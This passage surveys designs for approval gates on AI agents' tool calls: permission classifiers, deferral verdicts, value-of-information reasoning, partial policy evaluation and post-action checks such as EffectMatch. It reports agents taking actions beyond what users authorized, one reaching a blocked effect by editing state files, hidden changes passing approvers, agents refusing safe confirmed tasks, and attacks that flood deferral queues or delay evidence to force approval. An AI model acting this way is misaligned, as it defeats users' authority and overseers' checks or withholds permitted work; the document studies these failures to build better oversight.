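An independent test had already produced much worse results than Anthropic's. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the original version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request made the user's goal clear but left open which items it covered, how far the effects could spread or how risky the action was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81 percent of those that went beyond what the user had authorized.

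Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. Of the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues chose unusually difficult cases, so they don't regard these results as contradicting Anthropic's 17 percent. Together, the two studies' results suggest that the error rate depends heavily on how clearly users state what they want.

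Auto mode did worst on the cleanup of old files and other leftovers, where it missed 92.9 percent of the unauthorized actions. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents got the same effect by editing the files that record the system's state. Auto mode still allows most edits inside the project without review, so a classifier with better context would not catch these actions unless the gate also sent it the edits.

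## Allow, deny or wait

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks the deletion when the available context doesn't show which folder `$DIR` refers to. It would also block the deletion if the folder were known to be the wrong one. A gate that can only allow or deny has to use one of those verdicts even when information is missing. Some designs therefore add a third verdict, deferral, which holds the action until the approver has more information.

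### What a yes or no leaves out

*ToolFence* instructs its judge to deny any call it is unsure about, while other approvers let such calls through. Either way, someone who reads the verdicts later can't tell which calls the approver was unable to check. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a design for an approval gate, lists four cases that look the same in an execution log: a policy permitted the action, no policy covered it, a person approved it, or the gate failed.

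A log that records only verdicts doesn't show whoever maintains the gate which ones resulted from failed lookups. If 50 of 1,000 allowed calls went through because a database didn't respond, the log shows 1,000 approvals and no sign that the database needs fixing. The log also doesn't separate harmful calls, which should stay denied, from calls denied because a lookup failed, which may be worth retrying.

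Software can also mistake a failed lookup for a negative answer, such as concluding there is no outage when it cannot reach the monitoring data. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) guards against this by marking each required piece of evidence as resolved, stale, a failed lookup or an empty match. An empty match means the search worked but found nothing, which is good evidence only if the source is complete. A search that finds no complaints about a supplier proves little if another department keeps the complaints.

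*FinVerify* (2026) checks the work of financial agents. Its gate accepts a claim only if every required check passes, rejects it only if a check proves a violation, and otherwise abstains. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) has a similar rule for reusable agent skills, but sends undecided cases to testing or review.

A third verdict can become an excuse for not deciding. *Bounded Loops* (2026) therefore lets a gate report that it couldn't reach a decision only if the request was malformed or a protected reference file was missing or unreadable. If an agent submits an empty file for checking, the gate still has to rule on it, because having nothing to check counts as a finding.

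"Unknown" describes the approver's evidence, so a separate rule has to determine what happens to the call. A gate that fails closed blocks the call, one that fails open lets it run, and one that defers holds it while someone looks for the missing fact.

### When waiting pays

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *H* the loss from allowing a harmful action and *B* the loss from blocking a harmless one. The expected loss is *pH* if the approver allows the action and (1 − *p*)*B* if the approver denies it. If waiting reveals whether the action is harmful, the approver avoids both errors, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay causes a loss smaller than both *pH* and (1 − *p*)*B*.

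Suppose 4 percent of requests are harmful, and the loss is 100 for a false allow (*H*) and 1 for a false block. The expected loss is 0.04 × 100 = 4 from allowing and 0.96 × 1 = 0.96 from denying. An approver that can't learn more should therefore deny. If it can learn more by waiting, waiting is worth up to 0.96. Raising *H* to 1,000 doesn't change this figure, because the approver would have denied the action anyway and waiting can only save the loss from false blocks.

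Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026) traces the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 work and uses it to decide when an agent should ask its user a question.

New information is often imperfect. Suppose a check gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, for harmful and harmless actions alike. An approver that follows it makes a false allow in 0.4 percent of cases and a false block in 9.6 percent. With the costs above, the expected cost is 0.4 + 0.096 = 0.496, so the check is worth up to 0.464. The table shows how the result depends on the cost of a false allow, with *p* and *B* unchanged.

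| Cost of a false allow | Allowing costs | Denying costs | A perfect check is worth | A 90% check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |

The 90 percent check can't change the decision in the first and last rows, so it has no value there. In the first row, the harm is so small that the approver should allow the action even after a bad result. In the last row, a good result lowers the chance of harm from 4 percent to about 0.46 percent, but allowing the action would still cause an average loss of 4.6, so the approver should deny it without checking.

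*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that rely on remembered facts. As the possible harm grows, the best choice changes from acting to checking, if the check is not too burdensome. As the harm grows further, the best choice becomes declining without a check, unless the check is perfect. In the paper's example, a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago may be good enough for sending printed documents, but the agent should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

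They built a gate on this principle and varied only the stakes. It checked facts in none of the low-stakes cases, 15.8 percent of the medium ones and 62.8 percent of the high ones. At high stakes it let no harmful actions through, while a version that ignored the stakes had a harmful-action rate of 64.2 percent.

In a larger test on simulated phone tools, the gate again let no harmful actions through, but it approved an action in only 44 percent of 1,800 runs. On the AppWorld benchmark, it reduced harmful actions from 19.0 to 7.9 percent of the cases it could evaluate, but task success also fell, from 35.5 to 28.0 percent.

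The calculation also depends on whether someone can undo the harm. If restoring a wrongly deleted folder from a backup counts as a loss of 5, allowing the deletion has an expected loss of 0.04 × 5 = 0.2. Denying it has an expected loss of 0.96, so the approver should allow the deletion and repair any mistake. Without a backup, the loss from a false allow may be 100, and the approver should deny or wait.

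Irreversible actions also take away later choices. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) cites Arrow and Fisher's 1974 theory of irreversible decisions, which puts a value on the ability to respond to information that arrives after a first commitment. An approver can still send an email it has held, but can't recall one it has sent. If the agent can resubmit a denied call, a false block only delays the action, so the *B* in the formula should be smaller than the loss from never acting.

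### Three designs for an uncertain approver

The AARM specification by Errico includes a verdict called "defer". One of its examples is an agent that receives an ambiguous request and starts replacing passwords or keys outside the usual maintenance period. This may be legitimate, but nothing in the session shows whether it is.

The gate must defer a call in any of these situations:

- A rule refers to a fact that the session doesn't yet contain.
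- Two rules of equal priority give conflicting verdicts.
- The gate computes a confidence score, and the score is below a set threshold.

Any call that needs the deferred call's output has to wait too, while unrelated calls should go ahead. AARM also limits how many calls can wait in one session, and the gate denies any beyond that limit. AARM is only a specification, and Errico reports no tests of it.

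Ardur, software that checks tool calls against an agent's declared mission, can return the verdict "insufficient evidence". For example, an agent might ask to read `/tmp/{user_input}/report.csv` before the placeholder in braces has been filled in, so Ardur can't determine which file that is. By default, Ardur fails closed, meaning it blocks the call and records what was missing. The agent can then try again with the full path.

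An operator can instead let such calls run, with each record listing what the gate couldn't evaluate. Ardur's developers suggest this for internal data analysis, where agents often make speculative calls. For calls with unpredictable results, Ardur adds a check after the action. The developers say most calls in their tests were complete enough to evaluate beforehand, but they haven't published the numbers.

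In the third design, the agent stops and asks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, distinguish three gaps:

- **Specification gap:** the call lacks a required input. A user writes "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", but the company has two Sarahs, so the agent asks which one.
- **Verification gap:** the agent can't confirm the state of the world. After restarting a server, it checks whether the server is running, and hands over to a person if a few checks don't settle it.
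- **Authority gap:** nobody has clearly approved a high-impact step. The agent states exactly what it is about to do and asks for permission.

Software around the agent's tools pauses the tool call and reports what is missing, and a separate model judges whether the user has given permission, so the agent doesn't have to notice these gaps itself.

This is the only one of the three designs with published results. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested it on 120 hazardous and 24 safe scenarios in personnel work and server administration. They ran seven models with no policy, with a written instruction to be careful, and with the software checks. The table shows four of the models.

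| Model | Hazards stopped: no policy | Instruction | Checks | Safe tasks done: no policy | Instruction | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 63.3% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 75.8% | 90.0% | 29.2% | 8.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 81.7% | 90.8% | 45.8% | 62.5% | 91.7% |

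With only the instruction, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 safe tasks, although the user had already confirmed them. With the checks, it completed 22. But the agents with the checks were also told not to ask again once the user had said yes. That extra instruction alone could explain much of the recovery, and the study didn't test it separately.

The scenarios are also less varied than their number suggests, because a model paraphrased 24 originals to produce the rest. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian say that in the cases where the checks didn't stop a hazard, the agent had refused on its own before calling a tool. If so, some of these apparent failures may have caused no harm. But such refusals leave no record of what was missing, and an outside observer can't tell a deliberate pause from a crash.

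### Harm from the delay itself

Replacing a stolen password is urgent because the thief can keep using it. Suppose a false block in this case costs 50 instead of 1. Allowing the replacement still costs 4 on average, but denying it costs 48, so waiting can save at most 4. If each hour of delay costs 1, even a perfect answer has to arrive within four hours to be worth waiting for.

A gate can factor the harm caused by delay into the decision to wait, and it can sometimes reduce that harm. AARM permits a deferred action to go ahead under safe constraints. For instance, the gate might let the agent replace the stolen password but no others.

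This still requires someone to estimate the harm from delay, perhaps during an emergency. It also doesn't settle what to do when time runs out. AARM requires denial by default and forbids letting the action run because of a timeout. In this example, denial is twelve times as harmful as approval. An operator could approve emergency password changes in advance, but that standing permission might cover a change nobody would have wanted.

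### Too many questions

Every deferral that reaches a person adds to their workload, and the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. Errico acknowledges the problem and suggests grouping similar requests, adjusting thresholds to the risk, and having software collect missing context automatically. The value-of-information calculation also helps by ruling out questions whose answers couldn't change the verdict.

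In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study several agents that send questions to the same person. An agent that is missing a fact can search for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on that fact. After asking, it can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because the person can answer while the agent works. Whether it should ask also depends on which other questions are waiting, so agents can't make the best decision separately.

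In 864 simulated cases, their method for coordinating the questions reduced the total burden, including delays, searches and interruptions, by an average of 18 to 31 percent compared with three standard rules. But the model assumes that the person always answers correctly, however many questions arrive. The results therefore show how to save a person's time, but not whether fewer questions would lead to more careful answers.

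AARM protects the reviewer more crudely, by limiting the number of waiting calls and denying the excess. Someone might exploit this limit by making an agent propose enough ambiguous calls to fill the queue, which would block the agent's legitimate work.

### Answers that never come

The missing fact may not exist, or the person who knows it may have left the company. The obvious response is to limit the waiting time, and the calculation can help set that limit. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the fact is in the company's records, and that each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 40 percent chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't there, so the chance that the next search succeeds falls to 33, then 25, then 17 percent.

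If the answer is worth 0.96 and each search carries a penalty of 0.2, searching is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 21 percent. The gate should therefore stop searching after three failures. It should then deny the action if the penalty for a false allow is 100, but allow it if the penalty is only 10.

Security is another reason to fail closed even then. If a timeout led to approval, an attacker could get a harmful action approved by delaying the evidence. The same attack could work on an Ardur deployment that fails open, although the record would show what the gate hadn't evaluated. In Fatmi's tests, all 200 timeouts and emergency stops ended in denial or deferral. This shows that the mechanism works, but not that the limits were well chosen.

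Operators of Claude Code can add a hook, a program that runs before a tool call and can rule on it. One possible ruling is "defer", which has no time limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deferred call stays in the saved session, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default. Deferring works only when Claude Code runs without an interactive user and the agent makes one call at a time. Otherwise Claude Code ignores the ruling, and if the agent has made several calls at once, the call goes through the usual permission rules, which may allow it.

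Hook failures also have different results. If a custom hook written with Anthropic's developer kit times out, Claude Code blocks the call. If a hook depends on a tool server that isn't connected, Claude Code reports an error and continues. An operator who wants calls blocked whenever a hook fails has to check each kind of hook.

### Facts that change during the wait

Facts the gate has already confirmed can change while it waits for the missing ones. A fact confirmed at 5 p.m. may be out of date by 1 a.m., when the last answer arrives.

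A system can evaluate a deferred action again before running it. When someone resumes a deferred session in Claude Code, the hook runs again on the same call and can look up the current facts. Fatmi gives each permit an expiry time and requires a new evaluation if the action is delayed past it. As with ZeroGate's passes, the expiry time alone doesn't detect changes that happen before it.

Another fact can also be missing by the time the gate evaluates the call again, in which case the call has to wait again. Claude Code sets no limit on how often a hook can defer the same call. A limit on the total wait would end the cycle, but the gate might then deny a harmless action because the facts it needed, though each available at some point, were never all available at once.

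## Splitting one decision into several checks

Split evaluation divides one approval into several checks, so a gate can run each check when the facts it needs are available instead of waiting for every fact. For a refund, the gate might check the amount when the agent proposes it, the caller's identity once the customer has logged in, and the account's records after the payment.

### More evidence or more opinions

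Asking two approvers the same question isn't split evaluation if both see the same evidence. The second may notice something the first overlooked, as the second stage of auto mode's classifier does, but it can't supply a fact missing from that evidence.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 38 pairs of runs on simulated business tasks. (A different team wrote *Agent Approval Laundering*.) In each pair, one run made only the requested change and the other also made a hidden one. The information available beforehand was identical for both.

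Each of the 38 requests was the same for a pair of runs, one clean and one with a hidden change. GPT-5.6 Sol approved 8 requests and withheld approval from the other 30, so it let through 8 hidden changes along with 8 clean runs. More approvers reading the same information would face the same trade-off between blocking hidden changes and allowing clean runs. A check of the actual changes distinguished the two runs in all 38 pairs.

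### Carrying a condition forward

A gate can evaluate the part of a rule it has facts for and keep the rest as a condition. This is called partial evaluation in policy engines (programs that apply written rules to requests) such as the widely used Open Policy Agent (OPA) and Cedar. OPA's *Partial Evaluation* explains that ordinary evaluation produces a decision, while partial evaluation produces a new policy to apply once the missing values are known.

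Suppose a shop has a single rule about refunds: allow a refund if the amount is under $100 and the person requesting it owns the account. An agent prepares a $60 refund on Maya's account before the gate knows who is asking. The rule has two conditions:

amount < 100 and caller = owner

With the known values filled in, it becomes:

60 < 100 and caller = Maya

The first half is true, so the engine drops it and keeps only "caller = Maya". The gate can check that condition after the login without rechecking the amount.

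| What the gate knows | What remains of the rule | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| $60 refund on Maya's account | The caller must be Maya | None |
| $140 refund on Maya's account | No caller can satisfy it | Deny |
| Maya wants a refund on her own account | The amount must be under $100 | None |
| Maya wants a $60 refund on her own account | Nothing | Allow |

Splitting the decision lets the gate refuse the $140 refund immediately, without asking anyone to log in. *Partial Evaluation Cedar Meeting*, a set of notes from people working on the AuthZEN standard, calls this a "hopelessness" check, because it avoids the work of collecting facts for a request that is bound to fail.

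Real policies often contain prohibitions as well as permissions. In Cedar, a prohibition that applies overrides any permission. Suppose the shop also forbids refunds to suspended customers. If the gate has the amount of Maya's request, $60, but not her suspension status, the permission is satisfied but the prohibition might still apply, so Cedar returns no decision. It allows a request early only if at least one permission definitely applies and no prohibition could.

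When the missing facts arrive, Cedar checks that the complete request matches the earlier partial one. If the agent has changed the refund from $60 to $600, Cedar returns an error instead of applying the remaining condition to the wrong amount.

It then applies the stored conditions, not the original rules. If the shop lowers its limit to $50 while Maya is logging in, the $60 refund will still pass, because the stored condition only requires the caller to be Maya. OPA can cache partial results itself, and discards them when relevant rules or data change. A gate that stores the remaining conditions itself has to do the same, or apply the full current rules at the end.

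The gate also has to list which facts are unknown. According to Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference*, a condition fails if the value it needs is missing and the gate hasn't listed that value as unknown. Under the refund rule, this leads to a denial. But a rule that allows refunds unless someone has flagged the account would allow a refund whenever the flag was missing from the request.

Cedar is stricter about what may be missing. Its documentation says that the action and the type of caller, such as "customer", must be known, even if the individual caller is not. The circumstances of the request must be all known or all unknown. If the gate stores the amount and the time of the request as circumstances and doesn't have the time yet, it can't use the amount either.

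OPA's developers introduced partial evaluation to speed up decisions, not to handle missing context. In their test with 2,000 roles, it cut decision time from 45 milliseconds to 0.06, after 32 seconds of preparation. Cedar's version is still labeled experimental, and according to the meeting notes, customers who try it find it too raw and give up.

*Beyond Denial* (2026) applies partial evaluation to agents. In its demonstration, an agent called OpenClaw has to create a file but may write only in two temporary folders. Without partial evaluation, the agent tries a protected system folder, is denied, and then picks a permitted one. In the extended version, the software queries Cedar for the permitted locations before the agent chooses one and adds the answer to the agent's instructions. The agent's first attempt then succeeds.

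The gate still checks the actual call against the full rules. This is probably the safest way to use a partial result, because a wrong early answer can waste the agent's time but can't authorize anything. The demonstration covers one simple task, so it doesn't show how many denials the method would avoid in practice.

### Checking the call and then its result

Some facts don't exist until the action has run. If an agent sends a question to another language model, for example, the answer can't be checked in advance. Ardur handles such calls with two linked verdicts. Before the call, it decides whether the agent's mission permits the use of that model. When the answer arrives, Ardur checks it against the mission's conditions, such as a ban on instructions to delete files.

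Ardur signs a separate record for each verdict and links both records to the same call. An auditor can then see when the call was permitted but the answer broke a rule. In that case, Ardur can block later calls that depend on the answer, refer the matter to a person, or end the session. It can't retract the question, so the check before the call has to catch anything in the question that the other model shouldn't receive.

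Ardur's developers say they are least sure about answers that arrive in pieces. The current design gives its second verdict only after the whole answer has arrived, which is too late for a rule such as "stop if personal data appears in the first 10 kilobytes". They have a prototype that checks continuously but haven't released it.

*The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) extended access control from a single decision at the start to conditions that must continue to hold during use. A system could cut off a paid video when the viewer's credit ran out, or close an open file when its reader lost permission. Use can also change the facts being checked, as when each minute of video reduces the credit. The model places decisions before and during use. Slides from GMU LIST (2003), a group at Sandhu's university, mark decisions after use as not applicable. There is nothing left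 to permit by then, but a system can still decide whether to keep the result or let other work rely on it.

### Comparing approved and actual changes

Zhang and colleagues' system, EffectMatch, makes that decision by comparing the changes an application approved with the changes that occurred. In their main example, an agent marks invoice 4711 as paid. A database trigger, a rule that automatically makes a further change, adds a notification that nobody approved. The agent's command succeeds, and its text doesn't mention the notification.

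EffectMatch handles the command in five steps:

1. The application lists the changes it approves. Here there is one: the status of invoice 4711 goes from "pending" to "paid".
2. EffectMatch ties this approval to the current state of the task and to a single execution. If someone has blocked the supplier since the approval, it refuses to run the command.
3. It runs the command in a database transaction, which keeps the changes provisional, and records every write, including those made by triggers.
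4. It compares the recorded changes with the approved list and makes them permanent only if the two match. Here it finds an extra notification and cancels both changes.
5. It saves the verdict, and later steps, such as reconciling the accounts, have to read that verdict before they start.

The comparison has three possible results. If *A* is the approved set of changes and *E* the observed set, the result is "exact" when *E* = *A* and "diverged" when they differ. Both results require evidence that *E* is complete. If some changes might not have been recorded, the result is "indeterminate", even if every recorded change was approved.

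This comparison needs no judgement at the end, unlike Caper's trial runs, in which a model judges whether the effects fit the task. The judgement is needed earlier, in writing *A*, which can be detailed or coarse. A coarse list might permit 200 new rows in the customer table, but checking against it won't reveal that one row has the wrong name. Catching that error requires a list of every value, which someone has to work out beforehand.

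Many outside services can't hold a change for inspection before it takes effect. With these services, EffectMatch has to constrain the request before sending it and check the result afterwards. If the result is wrong, EffectMatch stops later steps but doesn't undo the change. In a test on GitHub, Zhang and colleagues altered the title of an issue (an entry in a project's task list) after each of 40 updates. EffectMatch detected the wrong title every time and blocked further work, but did not restore the title.

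### EffectMatch's tests

The main test used 12 public tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. Zhang and colleagues worked out the correct result of each task from the request, the initial data and the business rules. They then replayed the tool calls three times, both normally and with each of four faults. For comparison, they ran a simpler system that discards all changes if a tool reports an error.

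| Fault | Runs | Runs in which the result was wrong | Wrong results saved by the simpler system | Wrong results saved by EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change left out | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| One change made twice | 36 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| One value altered | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| An extra field changed | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

The 117 wrong results come from 39 combinations of task and fault, each run three times. EffectMatch rejected all of them and saved all 36 results from the normal runs. It also saved the 27 results that were still correct after a repeated change, while the simpler system threw away 12 of these because a tool had reported an error. Checking the result can avoid false blocks as well as false allows, because a change in the agent's steps doesn't always change the outcome.

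A larger test covered 206 tasks, again with three runs of each. EffectMatch saved all 618 normal results and none of the wrong ones. The simpler system saved 276 wrong results and discarded 21 normal ones.

These scores are weak evidence of how hard it is to write a correct approval, because the approved result for each of the 206 tasks was the saved outcome of an earlier run without faults. A company that wants an agent to do something new has no such outcome to copy. An exact comparison with the complete right answer will catch any difference in the data it covers, so the test mainly confirms that the software makes the comparison reliably.

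The 12 tasks are more informative because Zhang and colleagues derived the answers independently. In one task, a customer who ordered a phone and a case wants to cancel whatever can still be cancelled, but the phone has already arrived. The researchers' program had to determine that only the case can be cancelled, that the refund is 35, that it goes back to the original mix of payment methods, and that the order becomes "partially cancelled". A program that can calculate all of this could probably make the changes without an agent. The method therefore seems most useful when it is easy to state the right result but hard to predict how the agent will reach it.

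The faults were also artificial. In a further test with live agents, three setups each tried six tasks with and without EffectMatch, for 108 runs in total. All 108 produced the right changes, so there were no agent mistakes to catch. EffectMatch initially failed to save the correct results in 3 of its 54 runs, but saved them in a repeat after the researchers fixed how it finished a task.

EffectMatch typically added about one millisecond of delay on 18 tasks in local simulators, not counting the time the model or a remote service would take.

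### Acting first and undoing later

A system can also skip most of the check before an action and have a person judge the outcome instead, as Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose in *GOEX*. They argue that people find it much easier to look at the result than to read code and predict what it will do.

One of the two safeguards meant to make this acceptable is the ability to undo the agent's actions. The software might delete a message the agent posted in a team chat, or copy an email before the agent deletes it so that it can be restored. Saving every earlier state would take a lot of storage, so Patil and colleagues suggest grouping actions and saving the state only at certain points. A user can also ask the system to reverse every step of a task if one fails.

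The other safeguard, damage confinement, is for actions that no one can undo. The user limits the worst the agent could do, for example by letting it read email but not send any. The limits depend on how much risk the user will tolerate. Someone might accept that an agent will occasionally send a pizza to the wrong address but still deny it access to their bank account. The user sets these limits before the agent acts, so even this design keeps an early check, though a broad one.

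Tests of Caper support the claim that effects are easier to judge than commands, since the approver blocked far fewer harmless tools once it could see what they had done. But Caper showed the effects before they became permanent, whereas a person who reviews finished work has to notice the damage while it can still be repaired.

### Errors that nobody notices

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) argues for checks before the action because some errors produce no warning. If someone adds a line at the top of a file after an agent has read it, and the agent then tells an editor to replace lines 40 to 52, the editor will replace the wrong lines and report success. Later tests may not cover the damaged part, a reviewing model may miss it, and a person can't inspect everything a fast agent does.

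To measure this, Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files and changed the files slightly before applying the edits. When a file had shifted by one line, edits that used line numbers silently corrupted it 99.1 percent of the time. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never went to the wrong place, because an edit that found no match failed. However, only 17.6 percent of them succeeded on the altered files. Accepting approximate matches raised the success rate to 97.7 percent, but the remaining 2.3 percent were silent errors.

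The best method required enough surrounding text to identify the place and refused ambiguous matches. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials.

Such checks take little time. Althoubi's program checks whether a shell command's syntax is valid and whether the program and options it names exist. It caught 95.8 percent of invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10 percent of valid ones, usually in under 3 milliseconds. Checking only syntax and program names caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones.

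But these checks establish only that an action can run as written, so a valid command that deletes the wrong folder passes all of them. Althoubi excludes the agent's intent and deliberate attacks from the program's scope, so his results support adding a check before the action but not dropping the check afterwards.

A calculation shows how much acting first depends on noticing errors. As in the earlier examples, suppose 4 percent of actions are harmful, harm that stays in place costs 100, harm that someone undoes costs 5, and blocking a harmless action costs 1. If a later review catches a share *d* of the harmful actions, acting first costs on average

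0.04 × (5*d* + 100(1 − *d*)) = 4 − 3.8*d*

A perfect review reduces the loss from acting first to 0.2, while a review that catches half of the harmful actions reduces it to 2.1. Denying every action gives a loss of 0.96, so acting first is better only if the review catches more than 80 percent of the harmful actions. This assumes that reviewing adds no loss of its own and never reverses a harmless action. If nobody can undo the harm, the loss from acting first is 4 however good the review is.

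### A file edit, a payment and an email

The system can safely leave a condition to a later check if it can still hold back or reverse the action's effect when that check fails, or if the user can accept the loss. How much of the decision can wait depends on the action.

| Action | What the gate has to settle before the action | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | Whether the agent may change this file, and whether the text to be replaced is still there | Whether the new text is correct and works |
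| Making a bank payment | Who authorized it, the payee, the amount, and whether these are still current | Whether the bank paid exactly once and the accounts show it |
| Sending an email | The recipient, the text and the attachments | Whether it arrived |

If a project keeps old versions of its files, most of the judgement about an edit can come afterwards. A reviewer can read the finished change, run the tests and restore the previous text if necessary. This isn't safe if saving the file triggers another action. For example, if the project automatically publishes every change to its website, the reviewer has to check the edit before it is published.

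Most of the decision about a payment must be made before the money is sent, because the bank may refuse to return money sent to the wrong account, or the recipient may already have spent it. The later check matters because the connection may fail before the bank replies, and then nobody knows whether the payment went through. An agent that tries again may pay twice. EffectMatch would call the result of the first request indeterminate and block both the retry and any later steps until someone had found out whether the bank had made the payment. Asking for the money back, or paying again, is a new action that needs its own approval.

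Almost all checks on an email have to happen before it is sent. Patil and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends sensitive information to the wrong person instead of writing to the user's boss. They note that some services let a user take back a message for a short time, but after that an apology is the only remedy, and the recipient still has the information. An agent can instead leave a draft in an outbox, where a reviewer can check the finished message and its actual attachments before it is sent. This keeps the advantage of judging results.

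### What goes wrong between the checks

When a decision is split into several checks, an action can pass one check before the others are done. Recording it as "approved" at that point is a false allow, because the remaining checks could still fail. In the refund example, the gate has established that $60 is under the limit, but it still has to confirm that the caller is Maya. If it stores only that the refund passed, a stranger who asks for it next will get Maya's money. A gate that proceeds unless it receives a denial makes the same mistake when Cedar returns no verdict. The gate therefore has to record the remaining conditions and stop when there is no verdict.

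Work that depends on an action can also start before the later check has finished, which can make a reversible error permanent. Suppose a warehouse ships goods as soon as an invoice is marked as paid. If the result check fails an hour later, correcting the invoice won't bring the goods back. Zhang and colleagues found that when EffectMatch detected a wrong result but didn't save the verdict for later steps, a dependent action went ahead in all 20 runs, compared with none when the verdict was saved.

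Holding back later steps can stall correct work if no person or program is responsible for finishing the check. In 90 runs, Zhang and colleagues stopped the process after it had saved the correct changes but before it had saved the verdict. Without a verdict, EffectMatch rightly kept the next steps from starting. The programs that took over couldn't create one, so the next steps had to wait for someone to reconcile the records.

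Whoever makes the later check also needs independent evidence and the power to act on it. If the agent both writes the list of approved changes and reports what it changed, its report will match its own list. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a checker may be able to inspect the final state but lack the authority to stop a deployment. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agent systems they examined, 37 clearly described records of what agents did, but only 6 made clear where someone could intervene, 4 showed that whoever checked the work was independent of the agent, and 2 explained how to recover from a mistake. Some of these systems may have controls that their public documents don't mention, so the counts measure what outsiders can find out, not how often the controls are missing.
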